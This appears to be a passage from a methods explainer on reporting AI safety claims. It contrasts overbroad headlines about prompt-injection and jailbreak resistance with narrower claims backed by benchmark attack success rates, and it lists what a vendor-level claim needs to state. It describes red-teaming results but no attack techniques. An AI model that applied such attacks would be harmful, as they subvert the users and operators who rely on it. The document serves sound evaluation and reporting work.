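| Anthropic's models resist prompt injection. | On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 83.2% of the time against the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic published the Opus figure in July 2026 and the Haiku figure in October 2026. |
| Nobody can jailbreak OpenAI's models. | In July 2026, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol among 1,500 fixed chat attacks. They did not test Terra or Luna. |
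| The safety prompt works on Claude. | On 50 tasks that Opus 4.5 had failed in every run, the prompt cut failures from 50 to 25 for Opus 4.5 and from 49 to 42 for Sonnet 4.5. |
| The small model is as safe as the large one. | Attackers succeeded in 9 of 100 attempts against the small model and 5 of 100 against the large one. The small model could be up to 11 points worse. |
| Our assessment of the flagship covers the whole range. | Our smaller models know no more about biological weapons than the flagship and have the same filters. We have not compared their resistance to hidden instructions. |

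The supported versions are longer, and a headline won't hold them. A writer who is short of space can name the model instead of the vendor, which fixes the worst of the problem in a couple of words. Anyone who does want to make a claim about a vendor should name at least:

- the exact version of each model tested, and the tiers on sale that nobody tested;
- the rate for each tier, or the method used to combine them;
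- the kind of attack, the agent's task and the harness;
- the number of attempts per scenario, and whether the attacker adapted to each model;
- the safeguards in place, and whether customers get them through the API or only in the vendor's own products;
- the number of scenarios and runs, with an interval for each rate;
- who ran the test, and when.
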